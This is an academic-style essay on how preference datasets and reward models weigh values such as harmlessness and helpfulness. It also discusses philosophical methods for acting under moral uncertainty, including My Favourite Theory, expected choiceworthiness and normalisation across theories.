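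Revel and colleagues compared two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant, one trained without HH-RLHF and one trained with it. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these figures imply that the first model would prefer a plain, harmless text to an eloquent, harmful one that is otherwise alike with a probability of about 10%, and the second with a probability of about 78%. These probabilities measure how each model weighs harmlessness against eloquence, which a count of topics could not do.

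Privacy shows that a topic with little coverage can still have a large weight. Obi and colleagues found that rights and duties together cover only about an eighth of their HH-RLHF sample, and privacy can be only part of that. Yet Revel and colleagues list protecting privacy among the five features that most affect the second model's rewards.

One reason for caution is that the imprints are averages, so they can't show that privacy should count for more when a diagnosis is at stake than when a shoe size is. They also come from a reward model rather than directly from the annotators, and Christian's results suggest that another base model might have given different figures. Comparing two models with the same base reduces this problem, because the base alone can't explain the difference between them. The labels are also somewhat unreliable, since Revel and colleagues found that some changed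 when a different language model assigned them.

HH-RLHF is noisy. Even after training on it, the reward model scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs. In 8% of pairs, it had agreed with the annotator before training and disagreed afterwards. GPT-4 Turbo gave both answers the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of pairs. When Revel and colleagues read some of the pairs, they often couldn't tell the answers apart. Such pairs count fully towards coverage but contain almost no information about which value takes priority.

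Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, examined the annotators' own trade-offs more directly. They had GPT-4o judge which answer in a pair better followed each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", or whether neither did. A pair is a conflict if some principles favour one answer and others favour the other. Only conflicts can show how annotators weigh one principle against another, and they made up 15–20% of pairs in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University.

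For any two principles *c* and *c′*, Buyl and colleagues calculated how often the annotators' choice agreed with *c* in the pairs where the two disagreed. They then gave each principle a priority *w*, much as chess federations rate players, so that the formula

$$P(c \text{ wins against } c') = \sigma(w_c - w_{c'})$$

fits these results as closely as possible. It has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, except that principles now compete instead of answers.

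In the part of HH-RLHF about avoiding harm, the principles that ranked highest were rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom, though no principle won or lost every time. The low rank of helpfulness may reflect the task more than the annotators' own values. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the ranking depended on the question annotators were asked. The dataset records separately which answer is better overall, which is more helpful and which is safer. The rankings of principles behind the overall and safety choices differed on 32% of pairs of principles, even though the answers being compared were the same.

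These priorities still reflect both how much annotators value a principle and how much is at stake when it conflicts with another, because GPT-4o recorded which answer follows a principle better, but not by how much. If conflicts between being helpful and avoiding cruelty usually involve slight unhelpfulness and extreme cruelty, helpfulness will lose most of them even among annotators who value it highly. The method also compares two principles at a time without holding the other 19 constant, so free speech may lose partly because the answers that favor it tend to do worse on other principles. Regression accounts for the other principles better, but it doesn't isolate the cases where two principles conflict.

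Annotators also went against the principles when the principles didn't conflict. In 28.9% of the HH-RLHF pairs where every principle that distinguished between the answers favoured the same one, they chose the other. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) instead describes such cases as misreading or ignoring the text of the principles. The annotators may also have had a good reason that wasn't on the list of 21 principles, or GPT-4o may have misjudged the answers. Many pairs in HH-RLHF are nearly indistinguishable, so some of these choices were probably guesses.

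The final language model may not adopt whatever weights the data contain. A reward model based on Llama 3 and trained on HH-RLHF ordered 14% of pairs of principles differently from the annotators. A language model trained with the reward model's scores ordered 71% of pairs differently, about the same as before that training. But even when all the principles favoured one answer, the language model rejected it about two-thirds of the time, so it may have been bad at comparing answers when asked to.

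### When annotators contradict themselves

Every method so far takes the annotators' judgements as given. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether many of these judgements are preferences. They looked for cases in which one person had rated the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, one annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions to an exchange in which a user writes "Hello" and the assistant returns the greeting. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to nearly the same request in different words. When the same person rated two similar requests in PluriHarms, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in about 36% of pairs.

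Ghafouri and colleagues found that these errors don't mostly cancel out, as random errors would. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests, even though the requests and their coverage of topics stayed the same.

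The new labels aren't necessarily better. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the 13 points as the effect of filtering, but they calculate it as the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much. The scale may also account for part of the link between consistency and strictness. Someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 will rarely contradict herself by 15 points, whereas someone who uses the middle of the scale easily could. Filtering by consistency would then favour people with extreme views, whether or not they had thought harder about the requests.

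Filtering annotators in this way is a moral choice as well as a technical one, because the people who remain are stricter about harm. Ghafouri and colleagues found no demographic or psychological traits that predicted who would be inconsistent, which rules out the simplest ways of screening. They leave open whether filtering improves the reward models trained on the data.

### Values in real conversations

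Another approach is to examine a trained model's answers. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues started with 700,000 conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude models in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the answer called for judgement and not just facts, and used Claude to list the values expressed in its answers. They found 3,307 different values, with an average of four per conversation, so a method that allows one label per text would have discarded most of the values expressed.

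The most common values were helpfulness, in 23.4% of conversations, professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Practical and knowledge-related values made up more than half of those expressed. This resembles the pattern that Obi and colleagues found in the datasets. The data could have caused the similarity, but so could the fact that people mostly bring practical tasks to an assistant. The percentages aren't comparable because Huang and colleagues excluded simple factual questions, which are a large part of what Obi and colleagues counted. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that Claude may be biased towards identifying helpfulness in its own answers.

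Many of the rarer values depend on the topic. Claude's answers expressed "healthy boundaries" unusually often in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. A value can therefore be rare overall but decisive in the few situations that call for it. The nearest thing to a conflict was the 3% of conversations in which Claude strongly resisted the user, typically because the user wanted harmful or unethical content. These conversations show that harm prevention can override a user's wishes, but not how often it should have done so and didn't.

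Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, from July 2026, partly addresses trade-offs between values. It uses 309,815 conversations with three newer models to reduce the values they expressed to four axes. Each axis contrasts values that tend to replace one another, such as deference and caution. The analysis adjusts for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, so differences in what people asked for probably explain little of the remaining variation. Claude Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution and Claude Sonnet 4.6 towards deference, but each by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. The four axes account for only 15% of the variation in expressed values. Values that seldom appear together were not necessarily in conflict, so a model that often warns people about risks may still give way when a user insists.

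Researchers at Anthropic have also tested conflicts directly. They wrote scenarios that pit two of the 3,307 values against each other, so that an answer can hardly satisfy both, and gave them to twelve models from several companies. This design doesn't depend on how often a conflict arises in real use, so it could include the case of the sister and her brother's diagnosis even if no user had ever asked about such a thing. But it measures how a finished model weights values, and those weights could come from the annotators, the base model or a developer's written rules.

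## Following the likeliest theory or averaging over all of them

Testing how a finished model trades privacy against information doesn't show how it ought to trade them. The two best-known methods in the philosophical literature weight moral theories differently. My Favourite Theory (MFT) means doing whatever the theory with the highest credence recommends, so credences matter only for selecting that theory. Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) means choosing the option with the highest credence-weighted average of choiceworthiness, so a theory's influence depends on both its credence and how much is at stake if it is true.

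With *c(t)* for the credence in theory *t* and *t(a)* for the choiceworthiness of option *a* on that theory, MFT is

$$t^* = \arg\max_t c(t), \qquad a_{\text{MFT}} = \arg\max_a t^*(a)$$

and MEC is

$$a_{\text{MEC}} = \arg\max_a \sum_t c(t)\,t(a)$$

where "arg max" picks out the theory or option with the highest value. MFT needs nothing from the favourite theory except its best option, and nothing at all from the others. MEC needs numbers from every theory, on a common scale.

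### The case for following one theory

MFT is close to what many people already do. Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that people call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and then try to act accordingly. He and Olle Torpman defended MFT in 2014 on the grounds that it never compares one theory's units with another's and that it is immune to "value pumps" unless the favourite theory is itself vulnerable to them. A value pump is a series of trades that each look right by a person's own rule but together leave her worse off than if she had never traded.

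The second advantage is easiest to see next to a rival called My Favourite Option, which means doing whatever is most likely to be right. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, imagine Ursula, who divides her credence between three theories that rank four options as follows:

| Theory | Ursula's credence | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 33% | A, then A′, then C, then B |
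| Theory 2 | 33% | C, then B, then A, then A′ |
| Theory 3 | 34% | B, then A, then A′, then C |

Ursula starts with A. She swaps it for B, which is better on Theories 2 and 3. She then swaps B for C, which is better on Theories 1 and 2, and swaps C for A′, which is better on Theories 1 and 3. Each swap is probably right, but A′ is worse than A on all three theories. Under MFT she would follow Theory 3 throughout, swap A for B and stop.

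The simple version of MFT needs repairs. Suppose John is split evenly between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view and may follow either. He could then sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. To prevent this, Gustafsson and Torpman bar him, when theories tie, from following the one he violated most recently. When the favourite theory ranks the options equally, as Jane's does with the foie gras and the risotto, they use the next most credible theory to choose between them. MacAskill and Ord accept that these repairs work, though they make the view less simple.

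### Splitting a theory changes the answer

Their main complaint is that the verdict of My Favourite Theory (MFT), which follows the likeliest theory, depends on how theories are counted. Sophie has a credence of 40% in a non-consequentialist theory that forbids killing one person to save ten, and 60% in a utilitarian theory that requires it. Under MFT she should kill. She then learns that her utilitarianism covers two slightly different theories, and gives each of them 30%. Non-consequentialism is now her favourite, so under MFT she shouldn't kill, although she has learned nothing that bears on whether to kill.

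Gustafsson and Torpman reply that two theories count as versions of the same one if an agent is certain that she will never face a choice on which they differ. This makes the count less arbitrary, but it can produce many theories with very little credence each. In MacAskill and Ord's next example, Tracy has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know how much more, so her 98% is spread evenly over 98 versions, which differ in a few rare cases. When she has to choose between a larger total benefit and a slightly smaller one that is shared more equally, all 98 versions favour the more equal option. Under MFT, she should still follow utilitarianism, because her 2% credence in it is higher than her 1% credence in any single version of prioritarianism.

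Gustafsson has given up MFT for other reasons, but he still thinks this objection fails. He argues that anyone who finds the result absurd must be relying on one of two ideas. The first is that we should do what is most likely to be right, which is My Favourite Option and leads to value pumps. The second is that the 98 versions belong together, in which case there is a correct way to group theories and MFT can use it.

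I doubt that a single grouping could do this job.

The 98 versions agree about Tracy's present choice, but in the rare cases where they differ, treating them as one theory would leave MFT with no recommendation to follow. The right grouping would therefore have to change from one decision to the next. MEC avoids this problem because a theory with 60% credence adds as much to the sum as two copies of it with 30% each.

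A developer who followed only the largest value category would have the same problem. In the sample that Obi and colleagues labelled by hand, information seeking is the largest category, with 37% of texts. If they had split it into two equal categories, the existing "wisdom and knowledge" category would be the largest, with 31%.

### Ignoring the stakes

MFT also ignores how much a wrong choice would matter. In MacAskill and Ord's example, someone can seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others. She has 51% credence that harming people is no worse than letting harm happen, which would make holding back slightly wrong. She has 49% credence that there is an important difference between the two, which would make going ahead gravely wrong. Under MFT, she should go ahead, which seems reckless.

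Gustafsson gives a numerical version of this kind of case:

| Option | Theory 1 (51%) | Theory 2 (49%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 5 | 1 | 3.04 |
| Safe | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |

MFT selects the risky option because it is one point better on Theory 1, the likelier theory. MEC selects the safe option because it is three points better on Theory 2 and the credences are almost equal.

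He replies on behalf of MFT that "three points against one" is meaningful only if the two theories share a unit, and moral theories typically don't specify how their units compare. If one point on Theory 1 were worth ten on Theory 2, the stakes would be higher on Theory 1 and the objection would disappear.

That reply doesn't work when the theories obviously share a unit. In another of MacAskill and Ord's cases, a doctor called Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, a woman, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. Susan is certain that welfare adds up, but thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count fully or not at all. Giving Anne the whole vial produces 50 units of welfare for her and none for Charlotte. Giving Charlotte the whole vial produces 100 for her and none for Anne. Splitting it produces 49 for each.

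| Option | Chimpanzees don't count (50%) | Chimpanzees count fully (50%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the vial | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Anne's welfare has the same value on both theories, so nobody has to invent an exchange rate between them. Splitting the vial is clearly the sensible choice, but it is slightly wrong on each theory, so Susan can be certain that it is wrong. A method that always picks some theory's top-ranked option can never select it.

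### Why Gustafsson changed his mind

Gustafsson's own argument against MFT does not require comparing units of value across theories. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories and knows that a forthcoming paper will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6. After that, she will choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 on the theory the paper supports and 1 on the other.

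Under MFT, she should take the risky option whichever theory the paper supports. If Theory 1 is true, there is a 60% chance that the paper will support it and a 40% chance that it will support Theory 2. The expected value of her plan on Theory 1 is therefore 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and by symmetry it is also 3.4 on Theory 2. Always taking the safe option is worth 4 on both theories, so following MFT is worse in expectation whichever theory is true.

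She could avoid this by making a plan before the paper comes out and sticking to it. But she would then have to ignore a good argument after reading it, and Gustafsson sees no reason to privilege the time at which she made the plan. The case may also seem contrived because the stakes depend on what the paper concludes, so he constructs a more complicated one in which they don't.

The argument also counts against My Favourite Option and several methods based on voting between theories or rescaling them for each choice. Gustafsson concludes that anyone who refuses to compare theories must either accept plans like this one or let options that are no longer available affect the decision. MEC avoids both problems if the theories share a scale. This argument is a stronger reason to want a shared scale than the intuition about 51% and 49%, because it doesn't assume that such a scale exists.

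### The argument from analogy

The main positive argument for MEC is that we already know how to deal with uncertainty about facts. Kaczmarek and Lloyd, in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, set it out in three lines:

1. We should handle moral uncertainty in the same way as factual uncertainty.
2. The right way to handle factual uncertainty is to maximise expected value.
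3. So the right way to handle moral uncertainty is to maximise expected choiceworthiness.

The second premise is standard but disputed. Lara Buchak, for instance, defends a theory on which people may give extra weight to bad outcomes. MacAskill and Ord would accept whichever theory of factual uncertainty turns out to be right, and adapt MEC to match. But they insist on the first premise, and give three arguments for it.

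They begin by observing that we don't use separate decision theories for biology and for everything else, or for necessary and contingent truths. It would be arbitrary to make an exception for morality.

MacAskill and Ord argue that it makes sense to assign probabilities to moral claims even if moral truths are necessary. They give the example of a bet that pays $10 if the 1000th digit of π is a 7. The digit is fixed, and anyone with a computer could find it, but a person who hasn't worked it out should still have a credence of about 0.1 that it is a 7 and pay up to $1 for the bet.

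Their third argument is about someone deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that it's wrong to eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She also doesn't know whether her uncertainty is factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about which experiences make something a person. It seems bizarre that she might have to spend a lot of effort finding out which kind of uncertainty she had before she could decide, as she might if the two kinds called for different methods.

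The chicken example is persuasive, but it is an easy case. She fears the same wrong, eating a person, whichever kind of uncertainty she has, so the stakes are the same too. The example supports treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike when they involve the same possible wrong, but it doesn't help with a choice between theories that disagree about what wrongness is.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) press this point in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. A gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, but an absolutist about duties recognises only permitted and forbidden acts, while some utilitarians recognise only better and worse outcomes, and it is hard to see what scale would cover both. *There is no such thing as expected moral choice-worthiness* (2023) argues that, on very minimal definitions of a moral theory, the average that MEC maximises is undefined. MacAskill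 and Ord restrict MEC to cases where comparison is possible, so the lack of a common scale doesn't refute their argument but does limit how often it applies.

Kaczmarek and colleagues also find it more natural to look for the best compromise between theories than for the best gamble, and they quote MacAskill comparing moral uncertainty to finding a compromise between people who disagree. That comparison is doubtful when the uncertainty is one person's, because false theories, unlike people, aren't wronged by being ignored. It is much more plausible when the "credences" are shares of a population, but a developer who uses such shares can't rely on the argument from the π bet.

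How to treat factual uncertainty is partly a moral question, a further difference that Kaczmarek and colleagues mention only in a note. Someone can be unsure whether it's acceptable to gamble with other people's lives whenever the odds are good, and so be morally uncertain about the second premise. MEC can't settle that doubt without first assuming an answer about how to average.

### Jane's fortune

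Their last objection is that MEC gives the wrong answer about charity. In a case they call Torn Up, Jane wants to give away her fortune. She has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming distant children is worth five times as much as a dollar for local soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory that reverses that ratio.

If she gives *d* per cent of her money to deworming and the rest to soup kitchens, the choiceworthiness of her donations on the first theory is

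$$5d + (100 - d) = 100 + 4d$$

and on the second theory it is

$$d + 5(100 - d) = 500 - 4d$$

The expected choiceworthiness is then

$$0.6(100 + 4d) + 0.4(500 - 4d) = 260 + 0.8d$$

Expected choiceworthiness rises with every dollar the donor moves to deworming, so under MEC she should give deworming everything, for a score of 340. Dividing her money 60–40 would score 308. She should still give everything to deworming if her credence in the first theory were 51%, but everything to soup kitchens if it were 49%.

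Kaczmarek and colleagues think Jane should split the money in proportion to her credences, and they object that MEC would recommend this only by coincidence, because the returns to each charity would have to diminish at exactly the right rate. Suppose every doubling of a charity's budget did the same amount of good, Jane was its only donor, and each theory valued only its favourite charity. If the theories had equal stakes, MEC would then recommend a 60–40 split. But if each theory also gave the other charity a fifth as much weight as its favourite, as in Jane's case, deworming would get about 57%.

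How much this counts against MEC depends on how we'd judge the same numbers if the uncertainty were purely factual. Suppose Jane has no doubts about her values but doesn't know which of two charities is five times as effective, and puts the odds at 60–40. Splitting the money would again score 308 instead of 340, so she would expect to help about 9% fewer people. Few would recommend splitting to a donor who simply wanted to help as many people as possible. If splitting is nevertheless right when she is torn between moral theories, the first premise of the analogy is false.

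But the wish to split may have other sources, such as a cautious donor's desire to be sure of doing some good. That desire is a reason to split in both versions of the case, and it would support a more cautious form of MEC, which MacAskill and Ord already allow for. The intuition about Torn Up casts doubt on the analogy only to the extent that it is stronger in the moral version.

### Going beyond duty

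Other objections hold that MEC demands too much. Most people think that giving a large share of one's income to the poor is good but optional, while Peter Singer argues that it is a duty. Since nearly everyone agrees that giving is at least permissible, someone with even a small credence in Singer's view seems to have a reason to give and no reason not to.

MacAskill and Ord answer that people who reject Singer's view usually think they have good reason to spend money on themselves and their families, so giving it away has a downside if Singer is wrong. They estimate that it costs about $3,400 to do as much good as saving a child's life, and they think someone in a rich country would be obliged to pay that much even for a one in ten chance of saving a drowning child. They conclude that the stakes are at least ten times higher if Singer is right than if he is wrong, so anyone with 10% credence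 in his view ought to give. They also argue that the objection that MEC demands too much involves double counting, because the demandingness of Singer's view should already have lowered our credence in it.

Kaczmarek and Lloyd reply that this misdescribes common sense. Suppose you could stop a runaway trolley from killing five strangers by putting your legs in front of it. Common sense leaves the choice to you, without implying that you have more reason to keep your legs or more reason to lose them. MEC can reproduce this only when two options happen to tie, however confident you are that morality leaves you free to choose.

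They solve this by scoring each option twice, once for how strongly our reasons require it and once for how strongly they justify it. An option is permissible if its justifying score is at least as high as the requiring score of every alternative. On one view they use as an illustration, keeping your legs might score ½ for requiring and 10 for justifying, while saving the five scores 5 for each. Both options are then permissible. The objection seems right to me about people, who have their own bodies and lives to protect.

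It has less force for an AI system deciding what to tell a patient's sister, because the system gives up nothing of its own either way.

### Whether moral uncertainty should guide action at all

Externalists such as Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden reject both My Favourite Theory (MFT) and maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC). On their view, a person's moral beliefs make no difference to what she ought to do, so there is no separate question of what she ought to do given her moral uncertainty.

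Weatherson supports this with a case about self-interest. Bob could stop at an art gallery on his way home. The art is beautiful but won't move him. He thinks appreciating beauty probably isn't good for a person in itself, and in fact it isn't. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by going straight home, even though he would lose nothing by visiting and, as far as he knows, might benefit.

MacAskill and Ord point out that a dull hour in a gallery does have a downside. If Bob is instead choosing between two equally long routes home, they think he should take the one that passes great architecture. In their higher-stakes case, Charlie is fairly confident that only pleasure matters in life. Someone offers to plug him into a machine that would make his life slightly more pleasant but his friendships and achievements illusory. Accepting seems reckless, even if he happens to be right about pleasure.

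Charlie's case also bears on Weatherson's charge that people who hedge between moral views make a fetish of rightness. Charlie cares about his own life going well and is unsure what that involves. Similarly, someone who hesitates to reveal a diagnosis may be worried about wronging the patient without caring about rightness in the abstract.

In *Does mite make right?*, Hedden (2016) argues that the search for a method is "doomed to failure". Besides the problems with MEC itself, he thinks the reasons for wanting a theory of factual uncertainty don't carry over to moral uncertainty. In his example of factual ignorance, you give a friend with a headache some pills that turn out to be rat poison, and you may have had no way of knowing. But moral facts are accessible in principle, and ignorance of them arguably doesn't excuse anyone.

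The π bet answers the first point well. The digits of π are also accessible in principle, yet someone who hasn't calculated them would be foolish to bet as if she had. On the second point, Harman and Hedden may well be right about blame, but a method for choosing under uncertainty doesn't have to excuse the people who use it. A man who is 90% confident in a vile theory can follow MEC perfectly and still be fully to blame for what he does.

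The sceptics' alternative, "act on the true moral theory", doesn't help someone who doesn't know which theory is true, and an engineer couldn't build it into a machine. This objection isn't decisive, because most people don't know their exact credences either, so MEC is also hard to apply. The dispute matters less when the weights are shares of a population, because someone can agree with Weatherson about individuals and still use those weights for fairness.

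### Adjusting credences to the situation

MFT and MEC both use one set of credences for every option. Szabo and Modgil propose varying the credences with the situation and the act, which leads their firefighting robot to save a patient even though both of its theories favour saving the insulin.

They list several features of a situation that could make a theory less suitable. One is a shortage of time or computing power, which makes it hard to predict consequences. Another is uncertainty about long-term effects. A third is novelty, which causes trouble for theories made up of rules. A ban on vehicles in a park, for example, wasn't written with ambulances in mind. For each feature *l*, a number *g* between 0 and 1 expresses how well theory *t* copes with it when judging act *a*. The adjusted credence multiplies these numbers together and rescales the results to sum to 1:

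$$c_a(t) = \frac{c(t)\prod_l g_l(a,t)}{\sum_s c(s)\prod_l g_l(a,s)}$$

In the basic version of the robot's dilemma, the robot has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a theory of duties, whose only duty is to fight fires where someone is in immediate danger. The insulin is in the left room and the patient is in the right one. Judging the left room by utilitarianism requires forecasting how long the blockade will last, which the robot does badly, so utilitarianism gets a *g* of 0.1 there. Its credence for that room becomes 0.06 before rescaling, against 0.4 for the theory of duties. Dividing both by their sum, 0.46, gives about 0.13 and 0.87. In the right room neither theory needs a difficult forecast, so the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

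Szabo and Modgil also describe a more cautious rule, which takes the smallest of the numbers instead of their product. Under this rule, the credences for the left room are 0.2 in utilitarianism and 0.8 in the theory of duties. If utilitarianism scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, and the theory of duties scores them 0 and 3, the left room gets 0.2 and the right room 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. Ordinary MEC, with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 for both rooms, leads to the same choice because it gives the left room 0.6 and the right room 1.2.

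The adjustment does change the decision in their other version, where act utilitarianism and two-level utilitarianism both favour the left room but the adjusted MEC selects the right room by 2.61 to 2.2. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the overall ranking to place one option above another if every theory does. Ordinary MEC always satisfies this principle, because if every theory scores the left room higher and the credences are the same for both rooms, the left room's average must also be higher.

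That guarantee disappears when the credences differ between rooms. Two-level utilitarianism gives the right room a score of 3, while act utilitarianism gives the left room a score of 1. The right room will therefore come out ahead if enough credence moves towards two-level utilitarianism for the right room and towards act utilitarianism for the left room. Szabo and Modgil prove that the worse option can come out ahead in this way under both of their adjustment rules whenever one theory's score for it exceeds another theory's score for the better option.

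They defend the result as a form of Simpson's paradox, using the example of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. Men had a higher admission rate overall, but women had the higher rate in four of the six largest departments. The overall rate favoured men because more women applied to departments that rejected most applicants. The robot's scores reverse for the same arithmetical reason.

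The comparison with Berkeley explains the reversal but doesn't justify acting on it. The usual lesson from Berkeley is that the overall admission rates are a poor guide to how departments treated women, and that we should look at each department separately. If we did the same with the theories, the robot would enter the room on the left. An overall figure can be the better guide when a choice affects which group someone ends up in, but entering the room on the right doesn't make two-level utilitarianism any more likely to be true.

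The adjusted scores also depend on where each theory's zero lies, whereas choices under ordinary MEC do not. Suppose we add one point to both rooms on act utilitarianism. The difference between the rooms is still one point, so on an interval scale the theory hasn't changed. But the left room now scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8, and the right room scores about 0.13 × 1 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.74, so the robot now saves the insulin. Unless the theories have real zeros, its choice depends on where we arbitrarily place them.

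There is a simpler way to deal with poor forecasts. *Making decisions when both morally and empirically uncertain* combines MEC with ordinary expected value, so that each theory scores the possible outcomes of an act and the probabilities of those outcomes enter separately from the credences:

$$\sum_t c(t) \sum_o p(o \mid a)\,t(o)$$

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the blockade will end soon, in which case saving the insulin is worth nothing on either theory. The left room's score falls from 1 to 0.5 on act utilitarianism and from 4 to 2 on the two-level theory, for an average of 1.1. With the original credences, the right room gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. Saving the patient no longer goes against every theory, because two-level utilitarianism now favours it by 3 to 2.

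Szabo and Modgil don't claim that agents should adjust their credences by either of their rules. Their underlying worry is reasonable, because people answering survey questions about simplified dilemmas may have had reliable forecasts in mind. A developer who takes credences from such surveys should check whether respondents would still endorse the same theory for a machine that predicts badly. If they wouldn't, the developer has a reason to change the theory's credence for both rooms.

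### MEC in language models

In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) made an early attempt to apply MEC with language models. They trained three copies of DeBERTa, a small language model, on examples labelled for utilitarianism, duties and virtues. They gave the three theories equal credences because philosophers in a large survey divided almost evenly between consequentialism (32%), deontology (31%) and virtue ethics (37%).

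The combined model was right 82.3% of the time on a test of everyday moral judgements that none of the three separate models had trained on. Those models scored 76.5% for utilitarianism, 71.5% for duties and 77.1% for virtues. This is weak evidence that MEC is the right response to moral uncertainty, because combining several imperfect predictors often improves accuracy, whatever they are predicting. The test is also limited because it measured agreement with common sense, which Takeshita and colleagues hoped moral theories could help to correct.

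They then asked three doctoral students in philosophy to judge the model's choices between pairs of actions. Of the 16 pairs the students could assess, they agreed with the model on 14 and with Delphi, a model trained on about 1.7 million examples of common-sense morality, on 13. None of the students thought either model would help an expert, because neither model's output included reasons.

These comparisons may not have tested MEC at all. To put the theories on one scale, Takeshita and colleagues divided each model's scores by their standard deviation across the available options. With only two options, this makes the gap between them the same size for every theory that isn't indifferent. When three theories have equal credences, MEC then amounts to a majority vote, and the stakes, which are the main reason to prefer it, have no effect.

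The training data was also flawed, because the people who labelled the utilitarian examples judged the well-being of one person in each scene, whereas utilitarianism counts everyone affected. The tests included no real dilemmas, where an aggregation method matters most.

In 2024, Szabo and colleagues studied which methods keep theories with very low credence from dominating a decision. In 2025, Yuan and colleagues also had language models score behaviour under different moral theories, but they combined the models' scores only within each theory. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, from the same year, gives more credible theories strict priority instead of averaging across theories of different rank. This is closer to the version of MFT in which the second theory is used only when the first rates the options equally.

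## Putting theories on one scale and limiting extreme ones

MEC adds scores from different theories, so it needs an exchange rate that sets how many points on one theory equal a point on another. That rate can matter more than the credences. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) shows this by comparing total utilitarianism, on which we should maximise the sum of everyone's well-being, with average utilitarianism, on which we should maximise the average. A policy that quadrupled the population and halved average well-being would double the total, so it is required on total utilitarianism but wrong on average utilitarianism.

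Suppose we set the exchange rate between total and average utilitarianism by assuming that they agree on how much is at stake in a world with one person. In a world of eight billion, an extra unit of well-being for everyone is then worth eight billion points on total utilitarianism and one point on average utilitarianism. Someone nearly certain of the average view would still have to follow the total view in almost every decision about population. If we instead match the theories at a world of 10<sup>100</sup> people, the average view dominates just as completely.

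### Whether there is a true exchange rate

Edward Gracely argued in 1996 that judgements made under different ethical theories can't be compared, and Hedden agrees. Even a theory's complete ranking of options and gambles gives no information about any other theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that at least one of two conflicting theories is false, so it is unclear what could make a comparison between them true.

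One way to compare theories is to use something they agree on as the common unit, but this only works if they share that value in the right way. Someone unsure whether only welfare matters or whether beauty matters too would naturally give a unit of welfare the same value either way, as in the case of the doctor dividing a drug between a woman and a chimpanzee. MacAskill and colleagues show how easily this method fails.

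Treating the value of saving one life as a common unit for utilitarianism and prioritarianism gives different exchange rates for different lives, even though both theories imply that saving two people with identical lives is exactly twice as good as saving one. Suppose a drug would give Annie nine more years, and that the prioritarian theory measures the value of a life by the square root of its length. If Annie is 16, saving her is worth 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism, so one prioritarian point equals 9 utilitarian points. If she is 64, saving her is still worth 9 on utilitarianism but only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on prioritarianism, so one prioritarian point equals about 16.5 utilitarian points.

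MacAskill and colleagues nevertheless think that many theories are comparable. Baker (2024) explains in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that their account relies on a universal scale of choiceworthiness, which doesn't belong to any particular theory. Each theory places acts on this scale, much as rival weather forecasts give temperatures in the same units.

A universal scale fits some of the ways we ordinarily think. A woman who becomes a vegetarian for moral reasons may conclude that eating meat is far more wrong than she used to believe, which seems to compare her new view with her old one. But a universal scale also implies that two theories could agree about every choice and still be different theories, because everything matters twice as much on one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the question of what evidence could ever favour one over the other. Even if the scale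 exists, it's hard to see how anyone would find out where a broken promise, for example, belongs on it.

Makins's *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* proposes measuring how much the person deciding would desire each option if a given theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it. All the numbers then measure one person's desires, which makes a common scale more plausible. This is less helpful to a developer with thousands of annotators, who would have to compare the strength of different people's desires, a problem already familiar from economics.

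### Equal range and equal variance

We may have to choose an exchange rate even if there is no true one, or none that we can discover. Lockhart's proposal is to treat the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. This is range normalisation:

$$t_{\text{range}}(a) = \frac{t(a) - \min t}{\max t - \min t}$$

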